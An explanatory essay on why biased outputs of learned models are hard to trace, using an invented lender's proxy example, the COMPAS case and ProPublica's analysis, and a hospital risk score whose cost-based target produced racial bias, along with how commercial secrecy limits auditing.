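# Why biased outputs of learned models are hard to trace, and how commercial secrecy limits the search

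## What tracing a biased output involves

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted using data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote by hand. Banks use learned models to score loan applications, employers use them to rank job applicants, and chatbots run on very large ones. Some of their outputs are biased, meaning that they are worse for someone because of a group that person belongs to, or that they repeat a stereotype about a group.

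Tracing a biased output means explaining what caused it, whether the cause lies in the input, inside the model, or in how people designed and trained it. A borrower who was refused a loan may want this explanation to apply again with a better chance of success, or to prove discrimination. A regulator wants to know whether the lender broke the law, and an engineer wants to repair the fault. All of them run into opacity, which means they cannot see how the system reached its output. Sometimes the calculation is too complex for anyone to follow, and sometimes the owner refuses to disclose it. A court can order the owner to disclose the calculation, but disclosure does not make a complex calculation simple.

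### How a learned model gets its rule

Suppose a lender wants software that scores loan applications from 0 to 100. It has 10,000 old applications, each with the applicant's income, debts and postcode, and the score a loan officer gave. The lender's engineers write a short program that multiplies every item on the form by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. The weights are arbitrary at the start, so the first scores are meaningless. The program then goes through the old applications, compares its score with the officer's, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes, the program's scores are close to the officers' scores, and the engineers stop.

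The engineers wrote the instructions for multiplying, adding and adjusting, but how heavily a debt counts against an applicant was learned from old applications. The same code trained on different applications would have produced a different figure. A learned model is therefore source code plus data, as the lawyer Thomas Grant and the computer scientist Damon Wischik put it in *Show Us the Data* (2020). They contrast it with a hand-written program containing a line that denies a fish and chip shop licence to every woman who applies. Anyone who read that line would have clear evidence of discrimination. They think it almost inconceivable that an inspector could find the prejudice in a learned model by reading the program's logic, and they compare the attempt to looking for sexist thoughts in the wiring of a brain.

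The invented lender's model has only a handful of weights, and a patient reader could still make some sense of them. A neural network passes its input through many layers of such sums and may have millions of weights, or billions if it is a language model. Few individual weights have a meaning that anyone could put into words. The code and weights together completely describe how the network produced an output, but for Grant and Wischik this description no more explains the output than the biochemistry of synapses explains love.

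### How a deleted attribute comes back

Suppose that the old loan officers took 20 points off every applicant from an ethnic minority, but otherwise scored fairly and ignored the postcode. The lender learns of this and deletes ethnicity from the records before training. The city has two postcodes, North and South, with 5,000 applications from each. Minority applicants submitted 80% of the applications from North and 10% of those from South. For simplicity, incomes and debts are alike among minority and other applicants.

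The officers' scores still contain the deduction, and training still fits the model to those scores. The average deduction was 80% of 20 points, or 16, in North and 10% of 20, or 2, in South. Without an ethnicity column, the model with the smallest squared error takes 16 points from everybody in North and 2 from everybody in South. The weight on the postcode, which would have been zero if ethnicity had stayed in the table, now takes 14 more points from North than from South. The postcode has become a proxy, an input that carries information about a group even though the group appears nowhere in the model's data.

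The deletion has changed who loses points. Minority applicants now lose 14.4 points on average and majority applicants 4.5, so about half of the original 20-point gap remains. The 500 minority applicants in South lose 2 points instead of 20, while the 1,000 majority applicants in North, whom the officers never penalised, lose 16. If the form also asks for a first name or a school, the model can learn to combine these with the postcode to guess ethnicity more accurately, and the gap grows back towards 20.

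This lender could truthfully say that its model never received anyone's ethnicity, but that would not necessarily protect it in an American court. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that a firm can commit disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group, even if its algorithm had no access to race or sex.

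Removing the proxies does not settle the matter either. In 2019 the US housing department proposed to shield housing algorithms from claims of disparate impact (the legal idea that a practice's unequal effects can make it discriminatory, even without proof of intent) so long as they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) objects that, statistically, the presence or absence of such variables does not show whether a causal connection exists. A postcode that is a proxy for a protected attribute may also carry information about local unemployment, which does bear on repayment, and the single weight a model gives the postcode does not show how much of it comes from each.

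### Inputs, computation and origin

A woman in North scores 44 where the lender requires 50, and she asks why. Her question could mean three different things.

The applicant may be asking which inputs mattered. If the lender runs her application again with a South postcode and everything else unchanged, the score rises to 58 and she gets the loan, so the postcode was decisive. She may be asking what the model computed. For this small model, the answer is a sum that fits on one line, but for a neural network somebody would have to find out which internal parts carried the effect of the postcode through to the score. Or she may be asking what in the training or design made the model treat North that way. It did so because of the officers' old habit and because it was trained on officers' opinions when the lender could have used records of who repaid.

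Researchers, mostly in separate communities, have built methods for tracing an output to input features, to internal components and to training examples. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as one family. Each method scores every feature, component or example by its influence on a given output. The methods use much the same techniques, the simplest of which is to remove something and see what changes.

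Removing an input means running the model once more, but removing a training example, in the strict sense, means training the whole model again without it. Doing this for each of the lender's 10,000 records would take 10,000 trainings. Even then, the results would miss effects that examples have only in combination, and testing every possible subset of *n* examples would take 2ⁿ trainings. Some approximations need less computation, but *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that computing and storing a long list of numbers for every training example of a language model still takes a prohibitive amount of computation and storage. Scores for individual training examples also don't cover choices such as whose opinions to train on, which somebody has to find in documents or by asking the people who made them.

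Correctly identifying the inputs that influenced a model's output can still leave the origin of the bias unknown. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, mentions an audit of a résumé-screening algorithm in which the two strongest signs of good performance at one company were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Presumably some of the company's well-rated employees fitted that description, but a list of influential inputs does not contain the employment records that would confirm this.

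The Apple Card inquiry also depended partly on inputs. New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the card's credit decisions were discriminatory and in 2021 reported no unlawful discrimination. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) recounts that the bank could name the factors behind each complainant's result, such as credit score, income and missed payments. Such a list is useful to a complainant, but it would not expose a proxy by itself, because the invented lender could draw up an equally truthful list for every applicant in North.

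How far an outsider can trace a biased output depends on their access to the system. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as being able only to send queries to a system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the system's inner workings, including its weights and intermediate calculations. With black-box access, an auditor can repeatedly change the postcode in an application and check the score, which nobody can do with a human manager's hiring decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. White-box access lets an auditor study the computation but typically doesn't include the training data, so finding where a bias came from requires other records. A refused applicant usually has less to work with than any auditor, having seen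 only one result for one application.

### A gap between groups and one person's case

Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people apply to a firm, with similar qualifications, and a model picks whom to interview. It picks 150 of the younger applicants and 100 of the older ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand times. Had the older applicants succeeded at the younger group's rate, 50 more of them would have had an interview. (If the firm had only 250 interviews to give, an even split would have been 125 each and the shortfall would be 25. The size of the loss depends on what one imagines in place of the biased process.)

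The firm rejected 900 older applicants, and on these figures about 850 of them would have failed anyway. The figures don't show which ones. Each of the 900 has roughly a one in 18 chance of having lost an interview because of their age. If a court asks whether each applicant would have been interviewed but for their age, the more likely answer is therefore no every time, and it is wrong about 50 times. The 50 is also a net figure. The model might have deprived 70 older applicants of interviews and given interviews to 20 others who would not otherwise have had them.

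*Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (2018) distinguishes type causation, a claim about a population, from actual causation, the claim that a particular plaintiff would have escaped the harm if not for the protected attribute. Disparate treatment cases centre on actual causation, and in practice plaintiffs rely on indirect evidence, such as things people said or rules they applied inconsistently. A model trained on old records may provide no such remarks. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), it is still disputed whether that makes causation an insurmountable obstacle in cases about algorithms.

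Long before learned models, courts handled cases in which bias was visible in the totals but hard to trace to individual decisions. In *Hameed v. International Association of Bridge, Structural and Ornamental Iron Workers* (1980), the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered how a union and its training committee in St. Louis had chosen apprentices. Black applicants made up 202 of 1,180, or 17%. At that rate they would have filled about 67 of the 397 places, but they received 22. The court found the selection criteria discriminatory and calculated a shortfall of 45 places, to which any of 180 rejected Black applicants might have had a claim. It thought identifying the 45 would be too complex and uncertain, so it told the lower court to work out the pay lost on the missing places and divide the money among the whole class.

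In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works* (1987), a trial judge in Illinois called such sharing "no more than a surrogate" for what victims would recover if anyone could readily identify them. (An appeals court later overturned the finding of discrimination, on grounds other than the method of sharing.) The judge also relied on a principle directly relevant to opaque systems, that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of any uncertainty the wrong created. A court can therefore compensate a group without tracing any individual's loss. Most of the real victims then receive too little, some people receive money for a loss they never had, and no one finds out who the real victims were.

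A gap in results between groups can also be mistaken for unfair treatment. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) discusses philosophers' examples in which an algorithm's results differ between people in different rooms, although the room had no influence on how the algorithm classified anyone. Nobody in either room has been wronged by the difference. On this account, an individual has grounds for complaint when a protected characteristic made a difference to the decision in their own case.

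### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm works. First, companies and states deliberately keep systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical skill to read code, let alone weights. Third, a large learned model combines its inputs in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning, so even a specialist with full access to the system may be unable to explain a particular result.

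Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, uses a similar division and considers remedies for each category. Courts can order the disclosure of secret systems, and expert witnesses can explain systems that are merely complicated. For systems that are opaque by nature, he sees no settled remedy. Society may need new forms of explanation, may have to accept some decisions without one, or may decide to keep machines from making certain decisions.

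One way to tell secrecy from the other two in a particular case is to ask whether a competent engineer inside the company, with access to everything, could answer the question. At the invented lender, that engineer could answer it in an afternoon, and the applicant lacks the answer only because the owner won't give it. With a large neural network, even the engineer might fail, and publishing every weight would not help. Real disputes often involve both secrecy and complexity, and an owner who would rather not disclose has a motive to stress the complexity.

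### Trade secrets and the case for disclosure

Much of this secrecy takes the legal form of trade secrets. Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, protects information if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who work in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unlike a patented invention, a trade secret does not have to be published, and its protection has no fixed term. Trade secret protection could cover a model's source code, methods, research reports and data, among other parts, according to NYU JIPEL, New York University's journal of intellectual property and entertainment law.

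Model owners have serious reasons for wanting secrecy. A lender may spend years collecting records and refining a model, and a rival who obtained the weights would have the same model without doing that work. Secrecy also makes the score harder to game. If applicants learn that closing a store card adds nine points, many will close their cards without becoming any more likely to repay, and the score will then predict repayment less well for everyone.

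Tracing a biased output can also compromise other people's privacy. Grant and Wischik argue that because an output depends on the training examples, a claimant who suspects discrimination will eventually demand to see them. Those examples are other borrowers' records, so the two conclude that the law cannot fully deliver both privacy and explanation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related conflict over record-keeping. Reconstructing what a system did requires someone to have kept the data, the model version and the approvals, but privacy principles call for collecting little data and storing it briefly.

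But secrecy protects bad work as effectively as good work. Chesterman recalls that Volkswagen wrote code to cheat regulators' emissions tests, and that Uber built a version of its app to spot users who seemed to work for regulators. He also argues that the prospect of scrutiny improves decisions, and that some decisions, especially a judge's, are legitimate partly because the reasons for them are stated publicly. The person affected by an error may also be the only one with a motive to look for it.

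The strength of the owner's case for secrecy depends on what someone asks to see. The concern about copying is strong for the model's weights but weak for a table of approval rates by group, because no rival could rebuild the model from it. Gaming is a risk when people can easily change an input without changing what it is meant to measure, but a lender loses little if disclosure leads borrowers to pay off their debts. Other borrowers' privacy is a reason to protect the training records, but hardly a reason to refuse to tell an applicant which of her own details affected the decision.

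Disclosure can also stop short of publication. NYU JIPEL favours disclosure only to selected people, partly because this reduces gaming. Grant and Wischik doubt that supervised data rooms or a judge's private review would satisfy a determined opponent in court, though they acknowledge that neither had been tested when they wrote.

### Who answers for the result

Even a successful trace may leave it unclear who should be held responsible for what it finds. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that nobody can justly be held responsible for something they could not control. This causes little trouble with ordinary machines, because the manual states what the machine will do. The operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently. This arrangement works less well for a neural network,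 because its maker cannot read what it has stored. It works even less well for a machine that goes on learning in use, because what it has stored keeps changing and errors are an unavoidable part of learning by trial.

Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery, and the operator had no better control over it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one can justly be blamed under the traditional rules.

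One reply is that a maker who cannot predict a single output still decides whether to release the machine, after what tests and with what warnings. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. That is plausible for his other example, a vehicle exploring Mars, but much less so for a lender, which could keep its human officers, use a simpler scorecard, or test the model on old applications first.

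He also dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's performance because it does not rule out a particular error. This seems to me the weak point of his argument when it is applied to biased outputs, because a gap between groups is itself a statistical fact. Anyone who compared average scores by ethnicity could have seen the ten-point gap, even though nobody could have predicted which applicants in North the model would refuse. Many scoring models also do not learn in use. Their weights stay fixed until the owner changes them, although owners do change systems after release.

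*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) attributes the difficulty instead to what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands. Many people contribute to a model, and training combines their contributions into a single set of weights, so responsibility becomes hard to locate even though each person controlled their own part. At the invented lender, the officers who made the deductions, the engineers who trained on their scores and the manager who approved the release all contributed to the result, but an explanation that stops at the postcode mentions none of them.

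## COMPAS: a secret risk score in court

COMPAS is a set of scores that courts, jails and probation services in the United States have used to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Staff fill in a questionnaire from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new offence and one for a violent offence. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and now trades as equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret and does not tell defendants how much each answer counts.

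### What Eric Loomis asked to see

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment with high scores for every kind of risk it measured. It also included a caution that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

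Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Defendants in Wisconsin have a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, which includes a right to check the report the judge reads. Loomis argued that he could not check a score without knowing how the software weighed the factors behind it. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know this either, nor whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

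The court rejected Loomis's argument. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of times he had been arrested (12), and he could have pointed out any wrong answer. He could also have argued that other facts showed the score to be wrong. The judge had seen only the same copy of the report that Loomis had. This reasoning treats a correct list of inputs as enough to challenge the score, but Loomis could not have learned from the answers whether the formula gave any of them too much weight.

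Nobody in the courtroom knew how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state's lawyers believed that it assessed men and women identically and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court did not settle which account was right. It upheld the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, and a score that left this out would be less accurate for both. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had asked to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused over her objection.

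Instead of disclosure, the court imposed limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
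- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores place a disproportionate share of minority offenders in the higher-risk categories.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study validating it for Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe built COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

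A judge who reads in these warnings that the scores may overrate minority offenders still cannot tell whether a particular score of 8 should have been a 5, and so cannot correct it. Loomis's sentence stood. The trial judge had said that it would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the score had received "little or no weight".

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. The Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts, and practice elsewhere varied. In 2016 Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment, while Indiana's supreme court encouraged judges to use such tools but did not require it. Those rules cover risk tools in general, many of which are not secret. In 2024 the company equivant published a rebuttal of what it called misconceptions about COMPAS. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, an online teaching case,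 includes the rebuttal in its reading list.

### Error rates in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), one of the studies behind the court's warning about minority offenders, had appeared seven weeks before the ruling. Reporters at the non-profit American newsroom used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then searched court and jail records for new arrests within the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

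| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of all defendants rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a medium or high score | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
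| Share of those rearrested who had a low score | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who were rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two middle percentages. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a medium or high score, while white defendants who were rearrested were far more likely than their Black counterparts to have had a low one. Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same risk whoever receives it. By that standard COMPAS did reasonably well, since 63% and 59% are close. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel also rejected the charge of racial bias, which they attributed to faulty statistics.

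Both sets of percentages come from the same eight counts, and the difference in rearrest rates is what pulls them apart. Let *p* be the share of a group that is rearrested, *v* the share of its medium and high scorers who are rearrested, and *m* the share of its rearrested members who had low scores. The share of people with clean records afterwards who had a medium or high score is then

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

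If the chance that a person flagged as risky is rearrested (*v*) and the miss rate (*m*) are the same for two groups, the group with the higher rearrest rate (*p*) must have a higher false alarm rate. Equalising the error rates would have broken Northpointe's standard. If COMPAS's false alarm and miss rates had both been 30% in each group, a medium or high score would have meant a 71% chance of rearrest for a Black defendant and 60% for a white one. An imperfect score cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' rearrest rates differ.

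The rearrest rates are open to question. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had misapplied its two-year cut-off and kept too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but hardly changed the two error rates that ProPublica had stressed. A larger problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how many crimes Black defendants commit.

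### Rebuilding part of the formula

Error rates do not show what in the formula produced the gap. ProPublica partly addressed that question with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, it calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This suggested that the score depended on race, or on something closely tied to it.

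Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, disputed this after trying to work back from people's scores to the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners outlined the violent recidivism score but did not give the weight of each item. Being older, and being older at first arrest, lower the score, while a history of violence, problems with work or education, and past failures to comply with supervision raise it. The researchers had most of the answers about violence but none of the 12 about work and education. They couldn't simply fit a formula to the data they had, because it might attribute to age the effect of something unrecorded that is correlated with age, such as unemployment.

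They looked instead at the lowest score at each age. A 30-year-old who has just been arrested for the first time and gave the least risky answer to every question has nothing in their record that should raise the score, so it should reflect age alone. If the outline in the guide was accurate, the lowest scores at successive ages would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve. The researchers estimated that each extra year lowers the violent score (before the software converts it to the 1-to-10 scale) by 0.205 up to about the age of 22, but by only 0.026 after about 48.

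This matters for the argument about race because ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. On the estimated curve, the score falls about as much between 19 and 24 as between 24 and 34, but the regression treated 19- and 24-year-olds as the same age. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each age group, the regression would have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

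Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from each score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without the defendant's race. Including race barely improved the predictions. In one model of the violent score, it reduced the typical error from 0.460 to 0.447. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

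Their result weakens ProPublica's inference but does not prove the opposite. The error fell slightly in all eight comparisons they published, so a small dependence on race remains possible. Allowing for criminal history also leaves out any bias that entered through the arrests themselves.

Age explains part of the gap in error rates too. The 2018 preprint of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* tests a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule's false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The abstract calls such a rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, though the gap for COMPAS in the table above is about twice as wide.

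### What the researchers could not settle

After Rudin and colleagues removed the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remaining variation in the scores. They saw several possible reasons. Their records might be wrong, or the sheriff's office might have counted offences differently. The score might depend heavily on answers they had not seen, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Or somebody might be calculating the scores inconsistently. A defendant would want to know which of these was true, but only Northpointe could check.

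Northpointe answered some of Rudin, Wang and Coker's questions in a published commentary. Their paper *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) reports that the company called the equation in its guide an informal description and said that COMPAS counts arrests. They had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several. When they recounted by arrests, a clearer relation to criminal history began to appear, so at least part of their puzzle had come from not knowing what the software counted.

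Even the number of inputs was disputed. Researchers had repeatedly written that COMPAS used 137 variables. In 2018, equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these record a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later put the maximum number of inputs to the violent recidivism score at 26.

By their account, Northpointe's commentary also suggested that the score may be an ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. If so, the calculation would be about as simple as the invented lender's, and an engineer at Northpointe could have told Loomis what each answer added to his score. Secrecy kept him from finding out. Northpointe said every agency using its tools already had full access to the scoring process. Wisconsin's corrections department was one of those agencies,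 yet the state's lawyers could not settle how the score treated sex. In 2020 the company also said it was seeking to make the model public under a patent.

### Errors in the answers

A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez after a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only after the decision. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the wrong answer had altered his score. The court in *Loomis* assumed that a defendant who can check the answers can challenge the result. Rodríguez's case is hard to reconcile with that assumption, because he found a wrong answer but needed the formula to prove that it mattered.

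Nobody knows how common such mistakes are. If 1% of entries were wrong, nearly one defendant in four would have at least one error among the 26 inputs to the violence score. Rudin and colleagues found people in the Broward records whose scores looked too low for their histories. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had the lowest possible violence score. The researchers suspected missing or mistyped entries but could not confirm it. ProPublica found errors in its own data too. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4% had been matched to the wrong criminal record.

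Publishing a formula does not prevent data-entry errors. In California, somebody entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple, public scoring system, and the man was released and killed a bystander before his trial. But when the formula is public, anyone who finds an error can work out whether it changed the score.

### The case for readable models

Rudin argues more broadly that decisions with grave consequences for people should use models simple enough to read. Rudin and colleagues give an example that a computer search produced from data on past defendants. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. They do not recommend using this rule, but they cite research in which rules of this kind predicted reoffending as accurately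 as COMPAS and much more complicated models. COMPAS was not highly accurate itself. If medium and high scores are treated as predictions of rearrest and low scores as predictions of no rearrest, it was right for 65% of defendants on ProPublica's counts.

Such a rule would have answered most of the questions in this case. Loomis would have seen that being male affects the prediction only at ages 19 and 20. A 40-year-old whose file wrongly showed four priors instead of three could prove that the mistake changed the prediction. A judge could also consider a factor the rule leaves out, such as a drug treatment programme, without counting anything twice. The law professor Brandon Garrett remarked in a reply to the paper that, with a secret score, the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

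Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting intellectual property encourages companies to do research, but they think this argument is weak here because academics have built equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. They don't propose going back to judges' unaided judgement, which they consider inconsistent and also a black box.

The criminologist Shawn Bushway objected that a model based on past crimes ignores what people have done since to change their lives. Rudin and colleagues agreed and replied that reliable records of such efforts rarely exist, so a judge has to weigh them separately.

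In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. Rudin and her co-authors replied that in many real cases it would be much easier, and that ProPublica might never have written its article if COMPAS had been a known function of age and criminal history. They may be right about suspicions of a hidden use of race, but their reply does not answer her point about the data. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents will reach the example rule's "more than three priors" sooner for the same behaviour, and readers could not tell this from the rule.

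## A hospital risk score whose cause was found

Hospitals and insurers in the United States buy risk scores to find patients who need extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found racial bias in one widely used score and traced it to a single design choice. The maker had trained the model to predict how much a patient's care would cost, but hospitals used the score to measure how much care the patient needed. Unlike the outsiders who studied COMPAS, the researchers knew the model's inputs and what the maker had trained it to predict.

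### What the score decided

The score helped choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. At the hospital in the study, anyone whose score reached the 97th percentile automatically became a candidate for enrolment. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolment for their other patients above the 55th percentile. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

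### What the researchers held

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They had data from 2013 to 2015 on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients, based on self-reported race. They had each patient's score and the model's inputs, which were a year of insurance claims showing age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The maker had deliberately left out race. The researchers also knew the quantity the model had learned to predict (its target, or label), which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

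Finally, they could see what happened in that following year from the bills and the hospital's records of diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. Their analysis did not use the model's weights. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

### From the gap to its cause

The researchers began by comparing Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse test results for diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia at any given score. The researchers used earlier studies to calculate that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in the risk of death.

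A model can produce such a gap because it predicts poorly for one group, perhaps because its training data included too few people from that group. The researchers tested for this by comparing each score with the patient's actual costs in the following year. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Patients with the same score had roughly the same costs whatever their race, so the model was predicting costs as its maker had trained it to do.

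The remaining possibility was that cost and illness were related differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The difference was still $1,144 when patients were matched by their specific illnesses. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

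A model can predict cost accurately and still give a biased measure of need. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each chronic condition adds $4,000 to a patient's yearly costs, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally ill white patients. White patients with three conditions then cost $12,000, while Black patients who cost $12,000 have 3.45 conditions on average (3.45 × 4,000 − 1,800 = 12,000). A model that predicted every cost perfectly would give these two groups the same score, although the Black patients are sicker. More data or a better algorithm would not remove the bias, because it comes from predicting cost instead of need.

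### Changing the target

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three models of their own, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| The model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
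| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group with the highest risk scores, but that group accounted for somewhat less of the spending.

The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped a white patient above the enrolment line with a Black patient below it whenever the white patient was healthier, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used patients' real health during the year, which no model can know in advance. They also moved only Black patients above the line, so sick white patients below it stayed there. The model the researchers actually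 trained on illness reached only 26.7%, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to 46.5% to a change of target.

The best evidence about the commercial model came from its manufacturer. After the researchers contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing data, and the paper describes adding the change to the product as a goal.

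### What less access would have shown

Black patients made up 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of those who qualified automatically. They were over-represented because they were sicker, and their share should have been even higher. The scores alone do not show this, and someone with only the scores might have concluded that the model favoured Black patients, whose average score was also slightly higher (at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for white patients). An auditor with black-box access could not have changed a patient's race to see whether the score changed, because race was not an input.

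Adding health records to the scores would have revealed that Black and white patients with the same score were not equally sick, but not why. The model might have predicted its target poorly for Black patients. The researchers could rule that out because they knew the target was cost and could check the predictions against patients' bills.

The weights would have added little, because they would have shown how heavily the model counted each diagnosis and past bill, but not that the health system spends less on Black patients who are equally ill. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) makes the same point about explanations that look only at the model, which would probably have identified cost as important without exposing the unequal access to care behind it.

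The manufacturer could have disclosed the decisive fact, that the model predicts next year's medical spending, without giving away the model.

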